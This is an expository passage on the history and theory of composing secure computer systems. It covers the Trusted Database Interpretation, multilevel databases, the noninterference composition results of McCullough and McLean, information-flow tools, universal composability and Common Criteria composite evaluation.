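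Vendors could lose the savings without intending to redesign anything. Many databases' installation procedures inserted code into the core of the operating system. The Center warned that this would undermine the operating system's rating, even if the database itself ran as an ordinary program.

### Which class does a mixed system get?

A system can also meet the six conditions without clearly belonging to one class. Suppose the base replaces its operating system with a B3 model and adds an unprivileged database that meets only the C2 requirements. The Center thought that a C2 rating would be inaccurate and unfair to the operating system's maker, and that a B3 rating might be just as inaccurate and would make the class ambiguous. Depending on the details, an ordinary evaluation could legitimately produce any class from C2 to B3.

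The combination would be rated B3 only if it could have earned that class as a single system, so the database would need B3's structure and assurance as well as its features. Otherwise, the Center wanted a fuller description of the system instead of a rating.

The TNI's component rules had been more lenient, letting an A1 packet switch keep its class when a builder joined it to a C2+ file server. The team behind SeaView, a research project that had to produce an A1 database, argued for similar treatment under the name "balanced assurance". Its design relied on the operating system to separate the levels and used a less thoroughly assured database for discretionary control. The team reasoned that the whole system deserved A1 because the database could not break the label rules.

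Doshi and colleagues say the TDI fully supports the idea that a trusted component needs only as much assurance as its risks require. They treat the rating of the resulting system as a separate question, and state that a layered system could not receive a rating under the TDI. This claim is broader than the TDI's own text, which withholds a single class only when the layers are too unequal for one class to describe both.

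The Center's position is more informative for buyers, because they could not tell from an A1 label on SeaView which controls had received A1 scrutiny. But the position also gave vendors less reason to build such systems, since they could not advertise the operating system's class as the class of the whole system.

### Was the TDI too strict about trusted subjects?

Sandhu (1991) objected to the ruling on trusted subjects in the month the TDI came out, reporting in *Evaluation by Parts of Trusted Database Management Systems* that it had dismayed many vendors, evaluators and researchers. Sandhu thought caution was perhaps appropriate in a first attempt, but argued that the Center's general approach led to worst-case conclusions. Designers usually give a trusted subject a very specific task and very specific exemptions, but the TDI treated adding one like an arbitrary change to the operating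 system.

Sandhu illustrated this with two imaginary operating systems and two imaginary databases:

- OS-A has a single all-or-nothing privilege, like that of the Unix superuser. A program with this privilege escapes every restriction and can reach the operating system's own data.
- OS-B can exempt a program from the rule on writing for individual files only.
- DBMS-A runs entirely as one trusted subject, so it could leak its most sensitive data to its least-cleared users almost instantly.
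- DBMS-B runs as ordinary processes, one at each level, plus a single trusted process. That process coordinates the last stage of each transaction, so that all of its changes take effect or none do.

Sandhu ranked the four combinations by how much analysis of the whole system they should need, from most to least: DBMS-A on OS-A, DBMS-B on OS-A, DBMS-A on OS-B, and DBMS-B on OS-B. The first might need ten times as much analysis as the last. Sandhu presented this as intuition and called for systematic research to test it.

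The TDI allows more reuse than the objection suggests. It does not let a trusted database be evaluated by parts, so evaluators cannot promise in advance which results they will reuse. But they can keep any results that they can show the database does not affect, and the TDI says that the savings are often significant. Sandhu and the Center could therefore agree that some trusted databases need much less evaluation work than others.

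They disagreed about whether evaluators who knew the architectures could say so beforehand. DBMS-B on OS-B is the combination most favourable to Sandhu. Suppose its trusted process needs to write to just one Confidential file, which records whether each transaction succeeded. Evaluators would have to confirm that OS-B confines the process to that file and study what makes a transaction fail. If a Trojan horse in the Secret part of a transaction can make the Confidential part fail, it can send one bit to an accomplice with each transaction.

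Whether it can do so, and how fast, depends on the database's code and how the operating system runs it. Separate evaluations of OS-B and an ordinary database would not show this, so the Center had good reason not to offer a general rule. But evaluators would have to examine one small process instead of a whole database, and Sandhu wanted the criteria to recognise that difference.

The middle of the ranking is harder to defend. On OS-B, the exemptions for DBMS-A could still cover every file in the database. DBMS-A might then leak all the records, although it could not take over the operating system. On OS-A, DBMS-B has far less trusted code, but a flaw in that code could expose the whole machine. Which combination needs more analysis depends on both the size of the trusted code and the extent of its privileges.

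A designer could also avoid the problem by moving DBMS-B's trusted process into the operating system layer, provided the process did not depend on the rest of the database. Evaluators would have to treat the enlarged layer as an altered product. But if that layer passed, the rest of DBMS-B would be an unprivileged layer that they could assess separately.

Sandhu's most practical proposal was to change the Orange Book. The book had not been written for evaluation by parts, so an operating system earned no credit for privileges narrow enough to make a trusted database easier to assess. With additional criteria, database companies could have identified which operating systems would save them work.

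### The databases that vendors submitted

The Center initially selected three products for evaluation. Tech Monitor reported that they were Oracle version 7, for C2, and Trusted Oracle and a version of Informix, both for B1. Other vendors would have to wait a year or more. Tech Monitor also listed operating systems for Trusted Oracle, including Unix System V/MLS, IBM's MVS/ESA and HP-UX BLS 8.04, a Unix system that Hewlett-Packard designed to meet the B1 requirements. Informix's labelled product, OnLine/Secure, also ran on HP-UX BLS.

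In 1996, Doshi and colleagues described Trusted Oracle7 and OnLine/Secure as evaluated databases and noted that neither had aimed higher than B1. Like Trusted Oracle7's single-database mode, OnLine/Secure relied on trusted code. It could keep rows at several security levels in one table, and its own server separated them.

HP-UX BLS fell between Sandhu's two operating systems. It had separate privileges for writing to higher levels and for downgrading data, but also a broader privilege that covered both and let programs read higher-level data.

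The Orange Book does not require covert channel analysis below B2, so a trusted database was a smaller problem at B1. The products did not have to pass the analysis that Sandhu expected to be hardest for a database running entirely as a trusted subject.

Vendors seeking a higher rating faced an obstacle even if they avoided trusted subjects. Most databases use a large program called an SQL engine to answer requests written in SQL, the standard query language. They usually store users' access rights in tables and use the same engine to read and change them, so the whole engine becomes part of the trusted computing base. Doshi and colleagues considered a typical engine too large and complex for B2 or B3. The engine was included mainly for convenience and performance, and they thought vendors could write a small separate mechanism to manage access rights.

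Keeping the engine outside the trusted computing base limits what a rating can cover. Databases often restrict users with a view, a stored query that shows only selected records. Suppose a view shows the clerk only the records of the clerk's own unit. The database can check whether the clerk may open that view without trusting the engine, but the engine must be trusted to pick the right records. The vendors of Trusted Oracle7 and OnLine/Secure claimed only that their databases controlled access to views, not that they interpreted views correctly, and the Center's evaluators accepted this.

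One proposed remedy was to let untrusted code search the database and have a smaller trusted program check every record before the user saw it. The check would stop the engine from returning a record that the view excluded. But malicious code in the engine could still send signals by choosing which permitted records to return, so Doshi and colleagues doubted that the method could separate sensitivity levels in a highly rated system.

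### Doing without a trusted database

The Center advised buyers to consider whether they needed a trusted database. It described a command post where logistics, weather and intelligence staff share one computer but work with data at different levels. If they never share data, each group can run its own copy of an ordinary database at its own level. The operating system keeps the copies apart, so nobody has to evaluate the database. A single copy can serve all three groups if its maker designed it to keep their data and working storage separate.

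If the other groups need weather data, the staff can periodically copy it into their databases. The copies will be slightly out of date, but the Center thought this was often acceptable given the large reduction in cost and risk. The command post would have to buy a true multilevel database only if the groups needed to share data in real time. Even then, the Center recommended the simplest form that met the need, since giving a whole table one level is less complex than giving each row or entry its own.

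## Why can two secure systems form an insecure one?

A combination of systems can leak even when every part meets its specification and every message arrives as intended. In the combinations described so far, an engineer could trace the trouble to a part or a connection. Cascading requires flawed systems that an attacker can break, and the two computers used different codes for Secret in their messages. Researchers discovered the other kind of leak in the 1980s, while trying to define security mathematically for the trusted parts of a system.

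They needed a definition because the label rules do not bind trusted subjects, such as a file server that handles every level. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, point out that the standard model of the rules allowed for these necessary programs but did not specify how they should behave. The TNI's informal argument for combining reference monitors did not specify this either, because it concerned which accesses take place, not what a trusted program's outputs reveal.

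### Noninterference and nondeducibility

Two levels are enough here, high for secret information and low for public information. An event is an input or output at one of these levels. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur in one run of a system, and the set Σ of all such traces represents the system. The notation σ|<sub>L</sub> means the low events of a trace σ in order, which are all that a low user sees, and σ|<sub>HI</sub> means its high inputs in order.

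In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference for systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs, purge(*w*) the same sequence without the high inputs, and out<sub>L</sub> the low outputs that result. The definition is

out<sub>L</sub>(*w*) = out<sub>L</sub>(purge(*w*)) for every *w*.

At the air base, the clerk's screen would show the same thing whether or not the officer had ever used the computer.

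Many systems are less predictable. When several programs run at once, their relative speed can vary, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. In 1986 Sutherland proposed a more general property, nondeducibility. It requires that a low user can never rule out any sequence of high inputs that the system accepts:

For all σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> in Σ, there is a σ in Σ with σ|<sub>L</sub> = σ<sub>1</sub>|<sub>L</sub> and σ|<sub>HI</sub> = σ<sub>2</sub>|<sub>HI</sub>.

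Whatever a low user sees in one run, and whatever the high inputs are in another, some possible run contains both.

Nondeducibility seems a reasonable standard for a complete system. It requires that the clerk can never rule out that the high users did nothing. If the clerk learned a secret from the computer, the clerk could rule this out, because someone must have entered the secret as a high input.

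### McCullough's two machines

In 1987 Daryl McCullough showed that two machines can each have this property while the system formed by connecting them does not. In his example, both machines count high events.

Machine A receives high inputs and also produces high outputs at unpredictable times. At some point it produces the low output *stop*. It then produces the low output *odd* or *even*, depending on the total number of high inputs and outputs before *stop*.

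A low user of machine A learns nothing about the high inputs. If there were three high inputs, the result is *odd* if A has produced no high outputs and *even* if it has produced one. Either result is possible with any number of high inputs, because an extra high output can always change the parity.

Machine B works the same way, except that it receives *stop* as a low input instead of producing it. It is secure on its own for the same reason.

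When the two machines are connected, A sends its high outputs and its *stop* to B, and B sends its high outputs to A. High inputs can still reach either machine from outside, and a low user sees both final results. Each message between the machines is one event that both of them count. The table shows two runs, one with no high input from outside and one with a single such input.

| Event | A's count, no outside input | B's count, no outside input | A's count, one outside input | B's count, one outside input |
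| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A high input from outside reaches A | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| A sends a high message to B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B sends a high message to A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A sends *stop* to B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Each machine produces its result | *even* | *even* | *odd* | *even* |

If *k* high messages pass between the machines, and A receives *m* high inputs from outside and B receives *n*, then A's result is the parity of *k* + *m* and B's is the parity of *k* + *n*. The results differ exactly when *m* + *n* is odd, so if they differ, the low user knows that at least one high input came from outside.

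When each machine ran alone, its unpredictable high outputs hid the number of high inputs. Once they are connected, both machines count the same messages, so comparing the results cancels those messages out. Encrypting two messages with the same one-time key causes a similar failure. Each encrypted message is unreadable alone, but anyone who combines the two can remove the key.

The leak is only one bit, but a Trojan horse could use it to send a signal by entering either one high input or none. Brackin and colleagues add that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

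### A property that survives connection

McCullough's remedy uses the fact that A controls when *stop* occurs and B does not. If a high input reaches A just before *stop*, A can produce another high output first to restore the parity. B cannot delay *stop*, so a high input followed immediately by *stop* affects B differently from *stop* alone.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presented a property called restrictiveness that rules out this behaviour. Its definition treats a system as a machine that moves between internal states. Two states are equivalent, written *s* ≈ *t*, if they differ only in high information. Two sequences of events are equivalent if they contain the same low events in the same order. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

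1. It can accept any input in any state. Otherwise a refusal could itself convey information.
2. Equivalent inputs have equivalent effects. If *s*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *s*<sub>2</sub> and an input sequence can take the machine from *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub>′, then any equivalent input sequence can take it from *s*<sub>2</sub> to some *s*<sub>2</sub>′ ≈ *s*<sub>1</sub>′.
3. Equivalent states can produce equivalent outputs. If *s*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *s*<sub>2</sub> and the machine can move from *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub>′ while producing some outputs, then it can move from *s*<sub>2</sub> to some *s*<sub>2</sub>′ ≈ *s*<sub>1</sub>′ while producing an equivalent sequence of outputs.

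Machine B fails this test. A single high input contains no low events, so it is equivalent to no input. By the condition on inputs, B's state after one high input must be equivalent to its state before. If *stop* arrives next, it must lead to equivalent states with or without the high input. But B can then produce only *odd* in one case and only *even* in the other, which breaks the condition on outputs.

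Connecting two restrictive systems, A and B, produces another restrictive system. A state of the combined system is a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is a state of A and *b* is a state of B. Two pairs are equivalent if their A states are equivalent and so are their B states. The proof starts with two equivalent pairs, (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>) and (*a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>).

Each machine meets the condition on inputs for its own share of the inputs from outside, so these cause no difficulty. Suppose that A, in state *a*<sub>1</sub>, produces an output *e*. By the condition on outputs, A can produce an equivalent sequence from *a*<sub>2</sub> and end in an equivalent state. That sequence may differ from *e* in its high messages, some of which may go to B. B receives them as inputs, but its inputs in the two cases agree on every low event, so B also ends in equivalent states. The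 same argument works for outputs from B. Repeating it for each event shows that the combined system is restrictive.

In McCullough's pair, every high message that A produced to hide an input also changed B's result. If B is restrictive, its low behaviour does not depend on how many high messages it receives, so A can produce these messages without affecting it.

Because the combined system is itself restrictive, designers can connect it to others and need to analyse each machine only once. They also don't have to analyse untrusted programs that work at a single level. Brackin and colleagues show that such a program is automatically restrictive if it receives information only from its own level or below and sends only to its own level or above. A Trojan horse inside it is therefore harmless. This gives a mathematical reason why the TNI places untrusted hosts behind trusted interface units.

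### Why ordinary theories of composition do not help

Computer scientists already had general theories of how to combine correct programs. The best known, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, covers properties that are true or false of a single run, or trace, of a program, such as "the program never divides by zero" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Such a property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in that set.

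*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) showed that the security properties described here cannot be defined by a set of acceptable traces. Suppose security means that any low behaviour can occur together with any high behaviour. A system that can produce every conceivable trace is then secure. A second system, which produces only the traces in which each high input is copied to a low output one step later, reveals every secret. Since the first system can also produce all of these traces, any set of acceptable traces that allows the first system must allow the second.

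Whether a run reveals a secret depends on which other runs could have looked the same to a low user. Security is therefore a property of the whole set of runs, as is average response time, which can't be calculated from a single run.

A program can also meet a secure specification and still be insecure. Programmers usually regard a program as correct if it does only what its specification allows. Suppose a programmer builds machine A without its unpredictable high outputs. The specification allows every run of the new machine, but the machine's result now reveals the parity of the high inputs. An evaluator who had proved only the specification secure would miss this leak. This is another reason to doubt the last step of the TNI's thought experiment, in which a vendor could substitute another trusted computing base with the same top-level specification.

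### Product, cascade and feedback

McLean offered a theory for these properties. He observed that many of them have a common form: take any two traces of the system, combine parts of them in a given way, and the result must also be a trace of the system. He called the rules for combining traces selective interleaving functions, and used them to compare four properties:

- Separability: the high events of any trace can occur with the low events of any other.
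- Generalized noninterference: the high inputs of any trace can occur with the low events of any other, although the high outputs may have to change.
- Noninference: removing all the high events from a trace leaves a possible trace.
- Generalized noninference: removing all the high inputs from a trace leaves a possible trace, although the high outputs may have to change.

Separability is the strongest of the four and generalized noninference the weakest. McCullough introduced generalized noninterference to extend Goguen and Meseguer's definition to unpredictable systems. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, write it with the same formula given above for nondeducibility, but their traces record the inputs and outputs at each step, so the formula also fixes when the high inputs occur. Sutherland's nondeducibility requires only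 that the high inputs fit somewhere among the low events, a requirement McLean considered extremely weak.

McLean then considered three ways to join two systems. In a product, they run side by side without communicating. In a cascade, one sends its outputs to the other and receives nothing back. In feedback, each sends outputs to the other. The table shows whether the combined system has a given property when both component systems have it. The last row follows from McCullough's theorem.

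| Property of both parts | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Generalized noninference | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Restrictiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The parts of a cascade can also have different properties. McLean found that a cascade seems to keep one part's property if the other part has the same property or a stronger one.

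McCullough's example had not shown which feature of the connection caused the leak. McLean could identify it as feedback, since cascades, which have no feedback, preserve generalized noninterference. In a cascade, a change to the high inputs may force the first system to change its high outputs. The second system can accept these and adjust its own outputs, and no further changes are needed. With feedback, the second system's adjustment returns to the first, which may have to adjust again. For any finite length of time, there may be a pair of traces that fit together for that long, but no single pair that fits together forever.

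McLean also used another of McCullough's examples to calculate how much information can leak through feedback. The example has two components, each of which answers every high input with a high output. When a component receives or issues a low *cancel* command, it checks for unanswered high inputs. If there are none, it produces the low output *nothing-to-cancel* half the time.

Suppose the components work much faster than a Trojan horse can send them inputs. A component running alone always finishes processing its high inputs before *cancel* arrives, so the Trojan horse cannot affect what low users see. But in a feedback loop, each component's answer becomes the other's next input. A single high input then circulates indefinitely, so one of the components always has a high input waiting.

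Neither component alone could leak anything, but together they give the Trojan horse a channel. If it sends nothing, both components produce *nothing-to-cancel* a quarter of the time, and if it sends one input, they never both do. McLean put the channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the stated probabilities give 0.16.

McLean's framework does not cover every useful definition. A Trojan horse can choose its next input after seeing earlier outputs, so Wittbold and Johnson proposed nondeducibility on strategies, which requires that a low user be unable to rule out any strategy the Trojan horse might use to choose its inputs. Halpern and Petride proved that none of McLean's 81 basic types of interleaving function can express this property. A more general version of the framework can, but they doubted that it was the most natural setting for comparing security properties.

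### Making feedback safe

In 1995 Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Mantel (2002) explains in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that the method adds a delay to every loop that carries high events, so that no feedback arrives until after the next low event.

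Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved in *How and why feedback composition fails* that among components with generalized noninterference, only direct feedback between two components can cause a failure. If every feedback loop passes through at least three components, the whole system is secure without a deliberate delay.

A longer loop can be safer, as McCullough's machines show. Suppose B's high messages now pass through a relay on their way to A, while A still sends directly to B. A sends one high message, so both counts are 1. B sends one back, which raises B's count to 2, but the message is still in the relay when A sends *stop*. A produces *odd* and B produces *even* although no high input came from outside, so the low user can no longer conclude anything from a disagreement.

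With a direct connection, every message changed both counts at once. The relay does not take part in *stop*, so it can pass the message on before or after *stop*, which restores the uncertainty that the direct connection had removed.

### What each remedy costs

Designers can therefore require a stronger property of each component or restrict how components are connected.

Separability is the simplest of the stronger properties, but it prevents low events from affecting high ones. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) gives the example of a system that copies all low events to a high-level archive. The system reveals nothing to low users, but it fails separability because the archive's contents depend on what low users do.

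They proposed a weaker condition, the perfect security property, which allows this archive. They proved that a system built by connecting systems with this property also has it, and that any weaker property would let some information flow from high users to low ones. But the perfect security property protects high outputs as well as high inputs, which excludes some reasonable designs. Suppose a system confirms a clerk's order only after writing it to a high-level audit log. The confirmation reveals that a high output occurred, so the system doesn't satisfy the property, even though the clerk learns nothing about what any high user did.

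Restrictiveness protects only high inputs and would not exclude that system for this reason. But it makes verification harder, because engineers must prove more about each component than its security alone requires. Later researchers reduced this work, starting with Johnson and Thayer, who found a weaker property, forward correctability, that is also preserved however components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee thought it was the weakest such property, but Mantel found a weaker one. Because a weaker property is easier to prove, Mantel considered both restrictiveness and forward correctability obsolete.

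Mantel's proof method also shows what restrictions on connecting components must achieve. It merges a trace from each component into a trace of the whole system. If a change to the high events makes one component's trace invalid, that component's proof of security supplies a correction. The merge works if at most one component's corrections affect the other. If each component's corrections affect the other, both must meet further conditions, such as those in forward correctability.

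A component that handles only high events, or only low ones, automatically has most of these properties, although some also require it to accept every input. Designers can therefore concentrate on the few components that handle both kinds. The TDI's unprivileged database follows the same approach.

But restrictions on connection are useful only if someone knows how the whole network is connected. Direct feedback is also very common, since two computers form a feedback loop whenever one acknowledges the other's messages. The architect of a planned network can look for these loops and add delays, but a vendor who doesn't know which networks its product will join has more reason to prove a property that holds however the product is connected.

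Even the strongest of these properties concerns only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose a low output is either 0 or 1, and is 0 in 99% of runs with a high input and in 1% of runs without one. Both outputs are always possible, so a low user can never be certain whether there was a high input, but a Trojan horse could still send a fairly reliable signal. Zakinthinos and Lee accept that even a separable system can contain such a channel. A composition theorem for these properties therefore sets no limit on the speed of a covert channel.

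*Noninterference* properties that include probabilities can detect such signals. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) examines which of these properties still hold when processes run together. It also shows that almost all of them still hold when an engineer replaces a process with one that matches its behaviour step by step, including the probabilities. Matching behaviour this closely is a much stricter requirement than meeting the same specification.

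### A condition that practical tools enforce

The problem also affects tools that programmers use to check software for leaks. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) studied progress-insensitive noninterference, the condition behind several of these tools, including Jif, JSFlow, Paragon and the SPARK Examiner. The condition prohibits secrets from changing the content of public outputs but allows them to affect whether a program continues to produce those outputs.

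The tools allow this weakness because a program with a loop whose length depends on a secret might never reach the public output that follows. A stricter tool would have to reject the program or show that the loop always ends. The weaker condition treats two runs as matching if their public outputs agree for as long as both continue.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld combined two tiny programs. One reads a secret number and outputs a public 0 if the number is even, and nothing if it is odd. The other always outputs a public 1. Each program meets the condition on its own. The first meets it because a run with no output is consistent with a run that outputs 0, since the run with no output might be taking longer.

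When both programs run on a fair scheduler, each eventually gets a turn. If the secret is even, the public outputs can be 0 and then 1. If it is odd, the 1 must eventually appear with no 0 before it. The first public outputs of these two runs differ, so the pair fails the condition. Without fairness the pair would pass, because the scheduler could postpone the 1 forever and the run with the odd secret would have no public output.

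The programs don't communicate, so this failure does not depend on feedback. It occurs even though the second program meets progress-sensitive noninterference, a stricter condition under which secrets cannot affect progress.

The example is less alarming than McCullough's, because a 0 from the first program alone already revealed an even number. The weakness was in the condition, which did not count this as a leak. But a developer who has checked each program with such a tool cannot assume that the pair would pass.

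Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that the stricter condition still holds after composition, with or without a fair scheduler. They therefore consider the weaker one unsuitable for reasoning about programs that run independently. However, the stricter condition excludes any program in which a secret can stop later public output, such as the one that outputs 0 only for even numbers.

### Composition in cryptography and recent work

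Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) shows how to prove that a cryptographic protocol stays secure when combined with others. It compares a real protocol π with an ideal one in which a perfectly trusted party *F* performs the task, such as keeping bids sealed until an auction ends. The real protocol is secure if, for every attacker *A* on it, there is a simulated attacker *S* on the ideal one such that no efficient outside program *Z* can distinguish the two cases: EXEC(π, *A*, *Z*) ≈ EXEC(*F*, *S*, *Z*). Because *Z* can represent anything else that is running, designers can prove a larger protocol secure using *F* and then replace *F* with π. However, some tasks cannot meet this standard without outside help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in the same year that two parties cannot build even a digital sealed envelope this secure by exchanging messages alone. They also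 need something that both trust in advance, such as a random string that neither of them chose.

Cryptographers can also specify in *F* exactly what the protocol may reveal. Real systems often need to release some high information deliberately, but the definitions of McCullough and McLean have no comparable way to allow this. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) applies the comparison of real and ideal systems to such releases.

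*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) takes another approach, for programs built from components the developer may not trust. Most tools assume that if information may flow from X to Y and from Y to Z, it may also flow from X to Z. Nontransitive noninterference drops this assumption and attaches labels to components instead of variables. A developer can then let downloaded code add entries to a log for an administrator to inspect, without implicitly permitting any further flow. The paper also cites a machine-checked proof of a related property for the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, which shows that such proofs are feasible for real software.

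Researchers have found the same failure of composition inside a single processor. To save time, processors guess which instructions they will need and execute them early. Early execution can leave measurable traces of secret data even when the guess is wrong. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) gives a method for combining separate models of these guessing mechanisms. It proves that any program that leaks under one model also leaks under the combined model. However, some programs are secure under each model alone and leak only when the mechanisms operate together.

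## How do later certification schemes treat products built on certified parts?

The National Computer Security Center's 1990 environments guideline left the composition of trusted systems from evaluated components to future publications. The theorems of McCullough and McLean did not fill this gap, because they apply to precise mathematical specifications, which few commercial products had. Integrators had to build systems from whatever products they could buy, and in July 1994 the Center published two technical reports to help them. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book, later added formal procedures for certifying products built on certified parts.

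### Advice for integrators

*Turning Multiple Evaluated Products Into Trusted Systems* (Fowler and Gamble, 1994) advised companies that combine several products from the Evaluated Products List. Fowler and Gamble worked for Grumman Data Systems, which designed the Pentagon's multilevel system. They expected integrators to find duplicated security features more often than missing ones. For example, an operating system and a mail program may each have a login, access lists and an audit log, and these can conflict.

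Suppose one product clears storage before giving it to a user, and another clears it after a user releases it. Each product by itself prevents users from finding leftover data. But if storage passes from the first product to the second, neither clears it. Two machines running the same operating system can also cause trouble if their administrators define user groups differently.

Integrators have to switch off, limit or extend parts of the products they combine. Fowler and Gamble preferred to do this with the vendor's own configuration options and treated rewriting the code as a last resort. Any of these changes can invalidate the product's rating unless someone reviews the effects.

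In one worked example, an application must send its audit records to a central log. The integrator has to write two new pieces of software and three new interfaces, and disconnect the application from its own log. This leaves three of the application's functions, which used to manage that log, with no purpose. The integrator must document each addition and removal, analyse how it affects the rest of the system, and test that the changed mechanisms work and that overall protection has not fallen. In some cases, this could take longer than building a trusted system from scratch.

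Fowler and Gamble still thought evaluated products were the better choice, because the unchanged parts had at least been through an evaluation. But they did not discuss how to combine products of unequal strength. They also noted that only the accrediting official was willing to judge whether the integrator's evidence about the whole system was good enough.

*Use of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Johnson, 1994) dealt with military command and control systems that had never had a common design. They had grown as new parts were added to old ones, some from the 1970s. The parts followed different policies, few were on the Evaluated Products List, and officials were reluctant to recertify a working part whenever someone connected something new to it.

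Johnson proposed dividing such a system into "domains of constant policy". Each domain has a definite boundary and a single security policy, so certifiers can check it against one Orange Book class. They also need an interface policy for each pair of communicating domains, specifying what one may send and how the other must treat it, and a global policy for matters such as matching users' identities and audit records across domains and shutting the whole system down safely after a failure. If officials doubt that a neighbouring domain deserves its accreditation, they can send it less than the accreditation would permit.

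The method also extends the analysis of cascading. For each domain, the analyst calculates the ordinary risk index, how much the domain's connections raise that index, and how much the domain raises the indexes of others. An official can use the last figure to see where a stronger computer or a stricter policy would help the whole system most. According to Johnson, officials had been able to largely ignore cascading because the Defense Department's directive called for them to consider only directly connected systems.

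### What the Common Criteria certify

North American and European governments developed the Common Criteria in the 1990s to replace their separate national criteria. An Orange Book class combined a fixed list of features with a level of assurance, but the Common Criteria separate the two. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined the product. A laboratory usually does the evaluation, and a certification body reviews it and issues the certificate.

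Evaluators examine only the part of the product that the developer names as the target of evaluation. They do not check whether the assumptions about its surroundings are true. Customers have to check those themselves, and cannot rely on the certificate if the assumptions are false at their site.

Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) distinguishes three ways to join components. In a layered composition, one component runs on top of another and uses its functions, but the lower one does not depend on the upper. In a network composition, two components communicate over a defined channel. In an embedded composition, one component, such as a software library, forms part of a larger product, usually with nothing separating it from the rest.

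The criteria provide evaluation procedures only for layered products, the kind of system the TDI's conditions covered. For network compositions, they list some possible problems: the two components' access controls may protect different kinds of object, one component may violate the other's assumptions, and the combination may create a covert channel. For embedded compositions, they list the risk that either part may bypass or change the other's protection. Thirty-five years after the TNI, its international successor therefore had no equivalent to the TNI's rules for combining the ratings of network components.

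Whichever arrangement a developer uses, evaluators who reuse earlier results must still test the complete product and search it for vulnerabilities.

### Joining two certified products

One of the two procedures for layered products uses a set of requirements called the composition class, or ACO. It applies when the lower product (the base) and the upper product (the dependent component) have been evaluated separately. The evaluators concentrate on how the two interact.

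Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines three composed assurance packages for this purpose:

| Package | Design information that evaluators receive | Search for vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAP-A | A specification of the interfaces between the two products | A review of the combined product |
| CAP-B | The interfaces, and the design down to the main subsystems | Analysis and tests against attackers with "basic" attack potential |
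| CAP-C | The interfaces, and the design down to individual modules | Analysis and tests against attackers with "enhanced-basic" attack potential |

All three composed assurance packages require the developer to explain why the two products fit together and identify the base functions on which the upper product relies. Evaluators test the interfaces to those functions and repeat some of the developer's tests. CAP-A requires design information and test results from the upper product's developer but nothing from the base's developer. A database company could therefore use it even if its operating system supplier refused to cooperate. CAP-B minimizes the base developer's involvement, and CAP-C does not require access to all the evidence from the base's evaluation.

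This convenience limits the assurance that evaluators can offer. Attack potential measures the resources an attacker needs, including knowledge of the product. Evaluators with incomplete design information cannot thoroughly imitate an attacker who knows the design well, so the packages stop at enhanced-basic, two steps below the top of the scale. Evaluators test an EAL6 product against attackers with high attack potential, but a combination of two such products gets credit under CAP-C only for resisting enhanced-basic attackers. The TNI's rules would have given two joined components of the same type the lower of their two classes, whereas under ACO the result can fall well below both.

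The Common Criteria describe the other procedure, composite evaluation, as already widely applied in industry, but do not say the same of ACO. One reason is probably that ACO cannot provide the high assurance that payment and signature cards need.

EURO-MILS, a European research project, compared the two procedures for use in aircraft electronics. Evaluating a system in parts looked promising because the effort of evaluating it as one piece grows exponentially with its complexity.

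### Passing a report up from the chip

Composite evaluation developed around smart cards. A typical card combines a chip from one company with an operating system and applications from others. The chip company wants to sell the same chip to many card makers without having it evaluated again for each. The procedure works as follows:

1. Evaluators examine the chip. Besides their full technical report, they write a shorter one for later composite evaluations, and the authority that certifies the chip approves both.
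2. The card's software developer follows the chip's user guidance, which explains how to use its security functions safely.
3. A second team of evaluators receives the shorter report, the guidance and the chip authority's own report. They check that the software developer has followed the guidance, or has justified any departure from it.
4. They check that the right versions of the chip and software went into the card and that the companies delivered them securely.
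5. They test the finished card and try to break into it, using what the first team learned.

The shorter report is the most important part of this procedure. The full report contains trade secrets, so the chip company will usually not release it. The shorter one outlines the chip's design and describes the configuration the evaluators examined, the attacks they tried and the results. If an attack succeeds unless the software counters it, the report must explain the attack in enough detail for the second team to reproduce it. The chip company also decides whether to release the shorter report.

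For example, an attacker may be able to use a laser to make a chip miscalculate. The guidance might tell software developers to do the calculation twice and compare the results. The chip is then safe only with software that follows this instruction, and the second team has to test whether the card's software does.

The TDI required a single team to evaluate all the layers, but composite evaluation lets separate teams exchange reports. To make up for the lack of a single team, the rules specify what each team needs to know and make the second team responsible for a verdict on the whole smart card. The card's software can rely only on functions inside the chip's target of evaluation, and the chip's assurance level must be at least as high as the card's.

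The resulting certificate covers the entire card and can claim any level, including resistance to attackers with high attack potential. A buyer can compare it directly with the certificate of a card that evaluators examined all at once. Developers can repeat the procedure, for example by using a chip with an operating system as the base for a payment application. The third team may then need the reports on both lower layers.

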